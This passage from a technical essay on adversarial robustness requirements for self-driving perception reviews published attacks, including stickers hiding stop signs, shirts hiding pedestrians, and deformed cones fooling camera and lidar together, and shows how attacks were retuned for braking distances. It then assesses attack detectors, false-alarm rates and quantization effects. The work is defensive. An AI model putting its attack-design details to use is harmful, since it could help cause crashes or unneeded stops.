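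In operation, the safety cage makes clustering worse because once it rejects an object, it keeps rejecting that object whatever the later frames contain. This is a simple way to suppress ghost braking when there is a single object on the road. But an attacker would need to make a pedestrian look unfamiliar in only one frame for SMIRK to ignore the pedestrian from then on.

A per-frame limit also allows a component that never detects certain people. If it misses one pedestrian in fifteen in every frame and detects everyone else perfectly, its miss rate is 6.7 percent, which meets the 7 percent requirement. The requirement on five-image sequences is better because this component would fail it. A component that misses one pedestrian in a hundred in every frame, with the attacker choosing which one, would still pass.

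### High attack rates, no missed stops, then many

An attack that causes many missed detections may still do no harm, depending on when the misses occur. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed full-size stop signs with three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt's group. They filmed the signs from 45 to 4 metres away and measured how often four detectors found each sign in each of nine distance ranges. Then they simulated a car with a tracker, a planner and a controller, and randomly deleted its detections at the measured miss rates. The car never crossed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs per setting. Shen and colleagues had found much the same in simulation with two of their three attacks.

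The strongest attack had an average success rate of 71.2 percent over all nine ranges at the level of the detector, YOLO v2. But in the five ranges beyond 20 metres, the detector couldn't find the unaltered sign either. In the four nearer ranges, the attack hid the sign in 35 percent of frames on average.

The attacks failed mainly because they were weak at the distance where the car has to start braking. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLO v3 still found one of the attacked signs in 90.4 percent of frames, so the tracker was already following the sign.

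The researchers then redesigned the attacks to account for how a car approaches a sign. Earlier designers had optimised their patterns for all sign sizes equally. At constant speed, however, the number of frames in which a sign appears $s$ pixels wide is proportional to $1/s^2$, so the sign looks small for most of the approach. The researchers weighted the sizes accordingly and concentrated on the range between the braking distance and the farthest point of detection. Against YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the share of runs in which the car crossed the line rose from 0 to 100 percent.

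They did the same with a shirt printed to hide its wearer, which is closer to SMIRK's task. The share of simulated runs in which the car hit the pedestrian was:

| Speed | YOLO v3, original shirt | YOLO v3, redesigned | YOLO v5, original shirt | YOLO v5, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 0% | 50% | 0% | 70% |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 50% | 100% | 10% | 80% |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 80% | 100% | 60% | 90% |

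Each figure comes from ten runs, so it is rough. The simulation also deletes each detection independently within a distance range, whereas real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames. The 7 percent calculation has the same weakness. If a tracker drops an object after six missed frames, a 60 percent miss rate with independent misses has only a 4.7 percent chance of causing a drop in any given six frames. A real shirt with the same miss rate could cause six consecutive misses far more often, so the low collision rates may be too optimistic.

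A requirement should therefore apply its numeric limit to the stretch just before the last braking point, rather than to an average over 80 metres. At 60 km/h, misses at 60 metres matter little if the detector recovers by 40. Once the car is within 20 metres of the pedestrian, a detection can only reduce the speed of the impact.

### Cars that remember signs

The same research group later tried three attacks on four commercially available car models from 2023 and 2024 (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). They name five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but don't reveal which four they tested. They didn't know the cars' networks, so they optimised their stickers on two open-source detectors. They tested 30 combinations across stop signs and 25 mph signs. In 28 of them, the car recognised the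 sign every time. In the other two, the attack hid a stop sign from one of the cars in all three runs.

The researchers also found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears. They showed a sign to a parked car for one second, hid it, waited up to 60 seconds and drove on. The car displayed the sign as if it were still there until it had passed the spot. An ordinary tracker typically keeps an object for three seconds at most.

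Memory changes what a hiding attack has to achieve, because a single clear view of the sign defeats it. To estimate the effect, the researchers divide the detection distance $d$ into $n$ segments, take the attack's per-frame success rate $f_i$ in each, and calculate

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

where $t$ is the time the car needs to memorise a sign, so that $d/(vt)$ is the number of chances it gets. For three attacks whose designers knew the network, the average per-frame success rates of 57, 87 and 48 percent shrink to 6.6, 45 and 5.2 percent. Fake signs benefit from the same memory, since the car needs to detect one only once. In one pair of attacks by the same authors, the estimate for the fake sign was 88 percent, while the estimate for hiding a real one was 45.

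This formula multiplies success rates as if the segments were independent. A sticker that works in one segment is probably more likely than average to work in the next, so the product may understate a hiding attack's success rate. Memory also doesn't fully explain the road results. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on it, while two attacks fooled a car with memory.

The tests also made it easier for the cars to detect the sign. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph, at which a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with about three seconds at 35 mph. If a sticker has an independent 90 percent chance of hiding the sign in each second, it hides the sign for all 22 seconds in 10 percent of approaches and for all three seconds in 73 percent. The researchers ran each combination only three times, and a sticker that works on 60 percent of approaches would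 fail all three about 6 percent of the time.

The evidence from 2023 and 2024 suggests that stickers computed on a network other than the car's own seldom fool a commercial car, but that an attacker who knows the network and the braking distance can do much better in simulation. Neither study includes a targeted attack on a production car at normal speed.

### A car ahead that seems too far away

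A tracker or a memory bridges gaps in detection, but it gives less protection when the car detects the object continuously and places it at the wrong distance. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured such distance errors in Supercombo, the network in the driver assistance system OpenPilot. They altered the pixels of the vehicle ahead in recorded video and compared the predicted distance with the prediction for the original frames. When the vehicle was within 20 metres, random noise caused an average error of 0.3 metres, while Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, caused an average error of 34 metres. Beyond 20 metres, Auto-PGD's average error was about 8 metres.

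If the error makes a vehicle seem farther away, one stopped 15 metres ahead appears to be 49 metres ahead. A car travelling at 60 km/h that needs 20 metres to stop would then calculate that it has 29 metres to spare. The detector would still not miss the vehicle in any frame.

These results are for the network only. OpenPilot didn't drive, and the attacker changed the video frame by frame, which a printed panel can't do. In the same study, random noise reduced the detector's average precision on stop signs to 70 percent, while Auto-PGD, supposedly a much stronger attack, left it at 95 percent. Either the noise was larger or Auto-PGD was poorly tuned for this task, and a supplier who reported only the Auto-PGD result would give a false impression of robustness.

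### Four places to put the robustness

Hardening the network helps every function that uses it, but it can reduce accuracy when there is no attack. Chen and colleagues tried randomly resizing and padding the images, which cut the error under Auto-PGD attack from 34 to 5 metres for vehicles within 20 metres. For vehicles 60 to 80 metres away, the same defence introduced an average error of 24 metres in the opposite direction, even when the only perturbation was random noise. The first error can cause late braking and the second ghost braking. The requirement therefore needs to limit both errors, measured with the defence switched on.

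The benefit of adding a second sensor depends on how the software combines the two. Suppose that radar misses 1 percent of pedestrians and the camera 7 percent, independently. If the car brakes when either detects the pedestrian, it misses 0.07 percent. If it brakes only when both do, it misses 7.9 percent, more than with the camera alone. SMIRK requires both detections because its extra checks are mainly meant to prevent ghost braking. An attacker can therefore prevent the car from braking for a pedestrian by fooling any one of the checks.

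*Maps and memory.* A map can show stop signs, crossings and schools, but not where a pedestrian is standing. Remembering past detections also helps less with pedestrians than with signs, because pedestrians move. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers nearly half a lane in a second, so the car can bridge perhaps ten missed frames before the remembered position becomes misleading. It can't remember a pedestrian it has never detected. Memory can also prolong an attack. Wang's (2024) dissertation, *Novel Vulnerability Discoveries, Measurements, and Attack Designs for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, describes a method that fools the detector for a few frames and shifts the tracked position of another vehicle, an error that persists after the detector has recovered.

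*Speed.* Driving more slowly is the only one of the four that works without anyone knowing what the attack looks like. In the simulations with printed shirts, slowing from 35 to 25 mph cut the collision rate for YOLO v5 from 60 to 0 percent with the original shirt, but only from 90 to 70 percent with the redesigned one. The gain could be larger at 30 km/h, because the car then stops in 5 metres, and the redesigned shirts hid their wearer in at most 1 percent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. An attacker could design a shirt for that range instead, but Wang and colleagues found that attacks are generally weaker close up. The drawback is that everyone has to drive more slowly all the time, unless the car can recognise when it is under attack.

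I would make the vehicle-level requirement binding and let the manufacturer choose how to divide robustness between the network and the rest of the vehicle. The network supplier still needs its own robustness figure, because it doesn't build the car and can't test it. That figure should follow from the manufacturer's braking distance and tracker settings, and change when they do.

### One object, two sensors

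Redundancy is often the easiest way to make a calculated miss rate meet its requirement. The probability that a camera and a lidar both miss an object is the camera's miss rate multiplied by the lidar's miss rate for the objects that the camera misses. If each sensor misses an object once in a thousand approaches and the misses are independent, both miss it once in a million. But an attacker who can design one object to fool both sensors brings the lidar's miss rate for objects the camera misses close to 1.

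Wang reports using an optimisation program to find traffic cone shapes that make the camera network and the lidar network fail together. Paint affects a camera but hardly changes the distances a lidar measures, while a dent or bulge changes both the image and the pattern of laser returns. The deformed cones look like worn or broken ones. In 100 simulated runs with the driving software Apollo, the car hit the altered cone every time and never hit an ordinary cone. Physical tests covered a full-size printed cube in front of a lidar on a real vehicle, and a 1:6.67 scale model of a road with both sensors.

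A printed shirt, by contrast, changes the image but not the body's shape, so a second sensor that responds to shape should still detect the wearer. That helps only if the car may brake on that sensor alone. The cone doesn't show that someone could disguise a walking person in the same way, but a person can change their shape by carrying a placard or wearing a costume.

A safety case shouldn't multiply the miss rates of two sensors when the same physical property affects both, when one network processes both signals, or when either sensor can suppress the other's detection. The joint miss rate must be measured by exposing both sensors to the same attacked object at the same time.

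### The requirement that the braking chain yields

With invented figures apart from the braking distance, a requirement for pedestrian braking could be:

1. Function and operating conditions: the car stops before it reaches a pedestrian who stands or walks in its lane, at up to 60 km/h on a straight, dry road in daylight. For this, the perception component reports the pedestrian by 35 metres at the latest and then never loses him for more than three frames at ten a second. The car needs 20 metres to brake, which leaves 15 metres, or nine frames, for the tracker, the planner and the brakes to respond.
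2. Attacker's means: the attacker chooses the pedestrian's printed clothing and one rigid object of up to 60 centimetres in each direction for him to carry. He knows the weights of all networks, the tracker's settings and the braking distance.
3. Measure: the number of approaches in which the car touches the pedestrian, counted separately for each design. For the perception component, the testers count the approaches with a late report or a longer gap. They record the length of every run of misses and don't multiply per-frame rates.
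4. Threshold: no contact and no late or interrupted report in 60 approaches with any design, or with ordinary clothing. The car may brake without need in at most one of 200 passes by an empty lane. The manufacturer may count the second sensor as a backup only if the car also passes with the camera's output switched off.
5. Test procedure and effort: the testers spend 200 working hours designing clothing and objects against all sensors together, concentrating on the range from 67 to 35 metres. They choose the five worst in simulation and drive them on a track with a moving dummy. With ordinary clothing and the repetition without the camera, that makes 720 approaches, or 24 hours at two minutes each. The 200 passes take nearly seven hours more.
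6. Exact system version tested: the complete car, with version numbers for both sensors, the networks' weights, any safety cage and its threshold, the tracker, the rule that combines the sensors, and the brake controller. If the manufacturer raises the top speed or softens the braking, it recalculates the 35 metres and repeats the test.

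## Detecting an attack and stopping safely

A car fails the braking requirement above if its perception component loses the pedestrian. A more lenient requirement lets an attacker fool the network as long as the vehicle detects the attack in time and stops safely. The car then doesn't have to identify the attacked object. But it may also stop when nobody has attacked it, and some attackers want to cause unnecessary stops.

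### What the car does after an alarm

ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), defines a minimal-risk manoeuvre as one that brings an automated driving system to a minimal-risk condition. A minimal-risk condition is a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Typical triggers are a failed component, a car about to leave its intended operating conditions, or a driver who ignores a request to take over. Part 1 sets requirements and tests for the two simplest types, a straight stop and a stop in which the car also keeps to its lane.

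The car should stop in the safest achievable way, not the quickest, so without sudden hard braking. It may break traffic rules, for example by stopping in a lane. Once the manoeuvre has started, the system can't return to normal driving by itself, so a false alarm can leave the car standing in traffic. A temporary stop within the operating conditions still counts as normal driving, so a manufacturer could have the car slow down at the first suspicion and start the manoeuvre only on a firmer alarm.

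The standard does not cover how a system detects failures and decides to start the manoeuvre because, according to ISO, the industry has no general agreement on how to classify the many possible triggers. A car could therefore meet the standard even if its attack detector never went off.

A gentle stop must also start earlier. From 60 km/h, braking at 3 m/s² takes 46 metres, compared with 20 metres in an emergency stop. If the hazard is 80 metres away, the car must start braking within 2.0 seconds instead of 3.6.

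The manoeuvre has risks of its own. In October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. ISO expects collision avoidance to keep running during the manoeuvre, but after an attack the car may be relying on the sensor that the attacker has fooled.

### When stopping is worth it

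The requirement needs to specify a detection rate for each type of attack, the time from the first wrong output to the alarm, the number of false stops per hour, and the risk that a stop causes a crash. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, note that most research on safety monitors focuses on detection. They also recommend judging a monitor by whether it catches wrong outputs, because a network can process some unusual images correctly and fail on ordinary ones.

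The four figures belong together. Suppose a car meets $a$ attacks per hour, an undetected attack causes a crash with probability $h$, the detector catches a share $d$ of attacks, and any stop causes a crash with probability $s$. With $f$ false stops per hour, the system prevents more crashes than it causes if

$$a\,d\,(h-s) > f\,s$$

In an invented example, an attack occurs once in 100,000 hours and has a 10 percent chance of causing a crash. The detector catches 95 percent of attacks, and one stop in 10,000 causes a crash. Stopping then prevents more crashes than it causes only if false stops occur less than once in about 105 hours. If stopping is ten times as dangerous, as it might be on a motorway, the limit is once in about 1,060 hours.

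### Does the object move like its label?

A person crossing the road and a car driving ahead move differently in a camera image. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, used this difference to build a detector called PercepGuard. It ignores the pixels and checks what the tracker reports:

1. For each object, PercepGuard takes the position, height and width of the box around it in every frame.
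2. A small neural network with a memory that carries over from frame to frame guesses the object's class from this sequence alone.
3. If the guess differs from the label that the object detector gave, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

PercepGuard needs about five frames, which Man and colleagues convert to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But their driving videos have five frames a second, so five frames cover one second of movement. Their results don't show whether 0.17 seconds of movement would be enough.

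They tested patches that make the network label a car as a person, which could cause a following car to brake hard on a motorway. An attacker who knows about PercepGuard also designs the patch to change the shape of the box, from wide to upright. The detection rates were:

| Patch size in an image of 416 by 416 pixels | Attacker unaware of PercepGuard | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 by 20 | 99.6% | 98.7% |
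| 40 by 40 | 100% | 90.3% |
| 60 by 60 | 100% | 85.7% |

When the simulated attacker could alter everything except the sky, as with a very powerful projector, the rate fell to 42 percent.

The researchers tested PercepGuard on real roads and in a car park, showing patches and pictures on a 40-inch monitor mounted on a pickup truck or projecting them from the car behind. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. It missed two pictures of people, shown while both vehicles were driving at 2 mph, a normal walking speed. With only 45 attacks, the true miss rate could still be 13 percent.

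PercepGuard can't check an object that the network never detects, because there is no track to examine. So it would miss an attack in which a sticker hides a stop sign or a shirt hides its wearer. It is also unlikely to notice when the network misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, since both kinds of sign stand still at the roadside.

A sudden change of label is easier to catch. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) describes an LLM-based driving agent that compares seven frames. In one case, the car sees a stop sign in three frames, then the attacker changes the label to a speed limit, and the agent detects the inconsistency. But a real sticker is on the sign from the start, so the label changes only if the sticker starts or stops working as the car approaches.

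An attacker can also make false movement look smooth. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a fixed camouflage pattern shifts an object's estimated position as the viewing angle changes. The shifts are consistent over time, and the approaching car brakes unnecessarily. According to the paper, consistency checks and sensor fusion reduce this weakness but don't remove it.

### Checks against other sensors and cues

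Man and colleagues also gave PercepGuard the car's own speed and the object's relative speed, in simulated driving. A "person" who stays directly ahead of a car travelling at 40 mph is very probably a vehicle. The detection rate then depended on which sensors the attacker could manipulate. These figures are for an attacker who knows the defence and uses the largest patch:

| Sensors under the attacker's control | Detection rate |
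|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| All three | 72.7% |

Most of the gain comes from the speed sensor. To falsify its readings, an attacker has to get within a few centimetres of the car, so someone with a sticker or a projector can't do it. That difficulty is a better reason to trust the check than the percentage.

Detecting an attack on a sign requires other cues because signs don't move. Man and colleagues cite earlier work that compares a sign's colour, text and shape, on the principle that a stop sign must be an octagon. Such a check could catch a stop sign that a sticker has caused the network to misread as a speed limit, unless the sticker also causes the software to misidentify the shape.

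*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) compares the objects in a lidar scan with those the car would expect from motion. Its prototype detected false cars with a success rate of 98 percent and a recall of 91 percent, at 41 scans a second. The paper leaves smaller objects for future work. The detector in *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks an object by its estimated components. Attackers who know about it need changes 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks on trackers. This is an obstacle for attacks that use faint noise, but perhaps less so for those that use stickers, since a sticker can already turn white paint black.

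Networks that go straight from images to a driving path produce no boxes or labels for a detector to check, so the detector in *AD²* checks the images themselves. One part compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, and another compares two successive frames. In simulation, the detector identified every attack in 2,670 attacked samples and raised no false alarms in 1,780 normal ones. It takes 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a graphics card.

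The test was easier because the detector had trained on the same three kinds of attack: blur caused by sound, electromagnetic interference, and ghost objects added to the image. A printed sticker looks the same to all cameras and stays in place between frames, so there is little inconsistency for this detector to find. The safe stop that should follow an alarm is also left to future work.

Comparing frames can also correct an error without stopping the car. Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025), in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, combined three defences with a vote over successive frames. This combination reduced the attack success rate from 37.4 percent to 18.2 percent.

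### 108 false alarms an hour

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them, it raises 108 false alarms an hour, or one every 33 seconds. The invented figures above allowed one false stop in 105 hours, so if every alarm stopped the car, this detector would cause about 11,000 times as many false stops as allowed.

The usual remedy is to act only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, a run of $k$ would occur about $108{,}000 \times 0.001^k$ times an hour. Two in a row would happen about once in nine hours, and three about once in a year of continuous driving.

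Like missed detections, however, false alarms tend to come in runs. Suppose that 0.1 percent of frames still cause a false alarm, but each false alarm has a 90 percent chance of continuing into the next frame. The 108 flagged frames then form about 11 episodes an hour, each ten frames long on average:

| Alarms required in a row | Time they take | False stops per hour, independent | False stops per hour, 90% chance of continuing |
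|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 s | 108 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 0.07 s | 0.11 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 0.10 s | 0.0001 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 0.33 s | practically 0 | 4.2 |
| 30 | 1.0 s | practically 0 | 0.5 |
| 45 | 1.5 s | practically 0 | 0.1 |

Even if the vehicle stops only after 45 alarms in a row, it still makes one false stop in about ten hours, and waiting for those alarms takes 1.5 of the 2.0 seconds available before a gentle stop from 60 km/h.

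Requiring a long run of alarms also makes a real attack harder to detect. If the detector flags each attacked frame with an independent probability of 95 percent, it flags all of ten given frames only 60 percent of the time. Requiring only eight alarms in ten frames raises this to 99 percent. But neither rule catches an attack that hits only occasional frames. In the experiments of *AD²*, blurring only every eleventh frame cut one driving network's score from 100 to 36 on a single simulated route, and even a perfect detector would raise at most one alarm in any ten frames of such an attack.

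Published false-positive rates need converting to false alarms per hour before they can be compared with an hourly limit. PercepGuard's false-positive rate is 5 percent per tracked object. Man and colleagues used a dataset of 1,600 videos, each 40 seconds long, which contain about 130,000 objects in total, or roughly 7,300 per hour of driving. At 5 percent, that would be about 370 false alarms an hour. The true figure may differ, because they measured the rate on a small selection of these objects. They recommend sending the planner a warning instead of an order to ignore the object, which is sensible at such a rate.

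*AD²* reports no false alarms in 1,780 samples, which shows with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below 0.17 percent. At the simulator's 20 frames a second, that could mean up to 121 false alarms an hour.

### Detection is nearly as hard as recognition

It seems easier to notice that an image is suspicious than to label it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that under a norm budget the difference is small. Take a network that may reject an image instead of labelling it. It counts as robust around an image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within a distance $\varepsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects. Such a network can be turned into a classifier that always answers, and answers correctly for changes up to $\varepsilon/2$:

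1. The attacker supplies an image $\hat{x}$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$. If the network accepts it, the classifier uses the network's label.
2. If the network rejects it, the classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the network accepts, $x'$, and uses that label.

The search always succeeds, because the original $x$ is itself within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the network accepts it. The label is always correct, because any $x'$ that the search finds is close enough to $x$:

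$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

This classifier is too slow to run in a car, because its search covers about 10^11,726 images for a 64 by 64 crop and a detector budget of 8/255. It is still useful for checking claims about detectors. A claim that a detector has 90 percent robust accuracy at 8/255 implies that a classifier with 90 percent robust accuracy at 4/255 exists, but the best known result at 4/255 on CIFAR-10 was about 79 percent.

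Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 implied classifiers far better than any known. One reportedly reached 75 percent at a distance where the best classifier reached 30 percent. He argues that such claims are suspect, mainly because most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already shown how to bypass ten detection methods, many with attacks not designed around the defence.

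Letting a defence reject inputs helps a little, since it roughly doubles the perturbation budget the defence can cover. Among defences with proofs, one classifier reached 39 percent at 4/255, and a detector reached 37 percent at 8/255.

The theorem doesn't cover stickers, because the size of a patch isn't a distance in the mathematical sense. If $\hat{x}$ differs from $x$ by one sticker and $x'$ differs from $\hat{x}$ by another, $x'$ may differ from $x$ in two separate places. The same construction still gives a weaker result, that a network that either labels correctly or rejects every image with up to two stickers can be turned into a slow classifier that is correct for every image with one sticker.

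The best reply to Tramèr's result is that a car has more data than a single image. PercepGuard improved when it received the car's speed, which the attacker couldn't alter. But a classifier given the speed would improve too, so the gain comes from the extra data, not from detection being easier than classification. A supplier who claims high detection rates from the camera image alone should have to explain why the same method doesn't produce a robust classifier.

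### Attackers who want the car to stop

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco who opposed the spread of driverless taxis put traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars. The cars stopped and did not move until someone removed the cone. The activists needed no knowledge of neural networks, because they only had to trigger the cars' safety response.

An attack detector can give people who want to stop cars another way to do it. If a poster at a junction triggers the detector, 200 passing cars may stop there in a day without anyone having to be present. A more sensitive detector catches more real attacks but also makes these stops easier to cause.

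Anyone can already stop a driverless car by standing in front of it, but this is only a partial reply. It applies to one car in a slow street, not to a motorway, where nobody could safely stand, or to a poster that works on every car all week. A stronger reply is that removing the attack detector would not remove the problem, because the pattern in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* causes braking without one.

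Stopping is better than crashing in any single attack that would have caused a crash, but over a whole fleet the benefit of stopping depends on the balance between $h$ and $s$. Ferreira and colleagues give a similar example from emergency braking, where a car that stops for every object its laser senses would be too conservative to be of much use. One of the two driving networks tested in *AD²* failed to complete a quarter of its route, even without an attack, because it kept making unnecessary stops and ran out of time.

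The most convincing reply is to respond in stages. On a first alarm, the car slows from 50 to 30 km/h, which takes less than three seconds at 2 m/s², and compares the camera with its other sensors. It starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre only if the doubt remains and it can't rule out a hazard in its path. A poster that triggers the alarm then delays each driver by a few seconds. This works only if the other sensors can confirm that the lane is empty, so it helps more with a suspected obstacle than with an unreadable sign.

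### The requirement that attack detection yields

With invented figures, a requirement for a stationary vehicle ahead could be:

1. Function and operating conditions: the car stops behind a stationary vehicle in its lane, at up to 50 km/h on a straight, dry road in daylight. The camera network may mislabel or miss the vehicle. In that case, the car starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre by 45 metres before it and brakes at no more than 3 m/s². It needs 32 metres to stop, which leaves 13 metres, or 0.9 seconds, for the brakes to respond and as a margin.
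2. Attacker's means: the attacker may fix one printed panel of up to 0.25 square metres to a vehicle, or project light of up to 3,000 lumens on to it, continuously or in flashes. He knows the weights and thresholds of the network and the detector. He can't touch the speed sensor. One group of attackers wants a crash, and another wants cars to stop for no reason.
3. Measure: the number of approaches in which the car neither brakes normally nor starts the manoeuvre in time, counted separately for each attack. The testers also record the time from the first wrong output to the alarm, the false stops per hour of ordinary driving, and the stops that the second group causes beside an empty lane.
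4. Threshold: no failure in 60 approaches with any attack, and no false stop in 3,000 hours, which shows with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 hours. In 60 passes by a parked vehicle with a panel designed to trigger the alarm, the car may slow to 30 km/h but not stop.
5. Test procedure and effort: each group works for 200 hours, and the testers drive the five worst attacks from each. With an unaltered vehicle in the lane, that makes 660 runs, or 22 hours at two minutes each. For the false stops, 100 cars with human drivers run the detector in the background for 30 hours each, on the roads and in the weather where customers will use it. The testers check the manoeuvre itself with ISO's tests of basic function and driver takeover.
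6. Exact system version tested: the camera, the network, the detector with its weights and threshold, the rule that combines successive alarms, the other sensors it consults, and the software that plans the stop, each with its version number. A change to the rule for combining alarms requires both the attack runs and the 3,000 hours again, because it affects missed attacks and false stops at the same time.

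## Whether test evidence survives quantization, compilation and retraining

Every requirement so far ends with the exact version tested, because the verdict applies only to that version. But the network that engineers test on a workstation rarely reaches the customer's car unchanged. Engineers first round its weights to short integers so that it runs fast enough on the car's computer, a step called quantization. A compiler then translates the network into instructions for a particular chip, merging and reordering calculations. Months later, the supplier retrains the network and sends out an update. Each of these steps can change which attacks succeed.

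### Rounding the weights

A trained network usually stores each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with about seven significant digits. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, use a simple scheme that reserves $F$ bits for the fraction and replaces each weight $w$ with an integer:

$$\bar{w} = \mathrm{rnd}(2^F w), \qquad w \approx 2^{-F}\,\bar{w}$$

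Here rnd rounds to a whole number. With $F = 7$, a weight of 0.01 becomes rnd(1.28) = 1, which stands for 1/128, or 0.0078. The chip also rounds each layer's results, so errors pass from one layer to the next.

In the toy network from the section on pixel budgets, this rounding shrinks every weight by 22 percent. A crop with a weighted sum of 8 and a constant $b$ of −4 has a score of 4. The worst change within 8/255 lowers the score by 3.9, so the crop is just robust. After rounding, the weighted sum is 6.25 and the score 2.25, but the worst change still lowers the score by 3.0, so the network can now miss the sign. Rounding can also make a vulnerable crop robust, as it does for one with a weighted sum of −0.5 and a constant of 4. Deployment tools usually fit the step size to each layer, which makes the errors much smaller than in this example.

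Adding bits doesn't always bring a rounded value closer to the original. Rounded to one binary digit after the point, 5/16 becomes 1/2, with two digits it becomes 1/4, and with three it becomes 3/8. An input close to the boundary between two labels can therefore be robust at one precision, vulnerable at the next and robust again at a third.

Giacobbe and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained a network of 890 neurons to read handwritten digits, rounded it to between 6 and 10 bits, and determined for 244 images whether any change of one or two brightness steps could alter the label. They compared the results with proofs for the unrounded network:

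| Bits | Robust before rounding, vulnerable after | Vulnerable before, robust after | Attacks on the unrounded network that stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 8% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 20% |

At 8 bits, seven images that had been proven robust no longer were. Ordinary accuracy fell by the same 2.5 points as robust accuracy, so some of the seven may be digits that the rounded network misclassifies without any attack. Robust accuracy rose with the number of bits, from 69.7 percent at 6 bits to 91.4 percent at 9, but some individual images were robust at 7 bits and vulnerable at 9 and 10.

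The last column matters to testers who design attacks on the workstation copy, though it is based on only about 20 vulnerable images. Searching on the rounded network has its own difficulty, because rounding makes the slope flat almost everywhere and gives a search that follows the gradient little guidance. A repeated version of FGSM missed attacks on 1.6 percent of the images at 7 bits but missed none at 10 bits.

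### Patches on rounded networks

Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, tested patches, which are closer to stickers. They compared a 32-bit network with one rounded after training and one whose training had already simulated the rounding. A patch of 8 by 8 pixels succeeded on this share of images:

| Training and patch | 32-bit | Rounded after training | Rounding simulated in training |
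|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.2% | 85.2% | 81.6% |
| Training against patches | 40.4% | 45.4% | 40.6% |
| Training against patches, attacked with a 4-bit patch | 62.1% | 75.2% | 71.4% |

Quantizing a network after training it against adversarial patches removed some of the training's benefit, most of all against patches made at a precision that the training had not covered. A supplier that reports a 40 percent failure rate for the workstation version could therefore be delivering a network that fails on 75 percent of the images.

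Other results in the same study suggest the opposite. The researchers computed patches on 32-bit networks and tested them on 8-bit copies. The success rate barely changed for one network, from 84 to 82 percent, but fell from 96 to 42 percent for another. Guesmi and colleagues stress how well patches carry over, but the drop to 42 percent is more worrying for a tester, because an attacker who designs the patch for the 8-bit copy may succeed far more often.

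With faint noise, at a budget of 0.03, twenty steps of PGD cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 3 percent but left a network with simulated rounding at 53 percent, even without training against attacks. This result is suspicious because Madry's group reached only 46 percent by training against attacks, at about the same budget. The rounding probably spoiled the gradients that PGD needs, and a better attack would probably do more damage. The evidence on the defence that Guesmi and colleagues propose is also inconsistent. As precision drops from 32 bits to 2, the patch's success rate falls from 28.5 to 19.3 percent in one set of results and rises from 24.8 to 31.3 percent in another, both on CIFAR-10.

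*Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites earlier work in which 8-bit networks on small devices resisted some attacks better than their full-precision originals, but criticizes those tests for only reusing existing attacks. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that quantizing a trained network largely preserves its accuracy on clean images but can severely reduce its robustness to rain, glare and similar conditions. Testing the quantized network only on clean images would miss this loss.

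These measurements all come from classifiers and digital images, so they don't give a correction factor for a car's detector and a printed sticker. The effect of quantization ranged from almost nothing to more than 50 points, in both directions. The only safe course is to attack the quantized network itself.

### The same weights with different arithmetic

A compiler may merge a layer with the one that follows, or replace a convolution, the operation that slides a small filter across the image, with a faster equivalent. These changes make no mathematical difference, but a computer rounds after every operation, so changing the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating point, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 3 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, whereas subtracting 100 million before adding 3 gives 3.

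Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such differences to break networks with a proof of robustness. They took two small networks and a program that proves robustness within an L-infinity budget, and proceeded in three steps:

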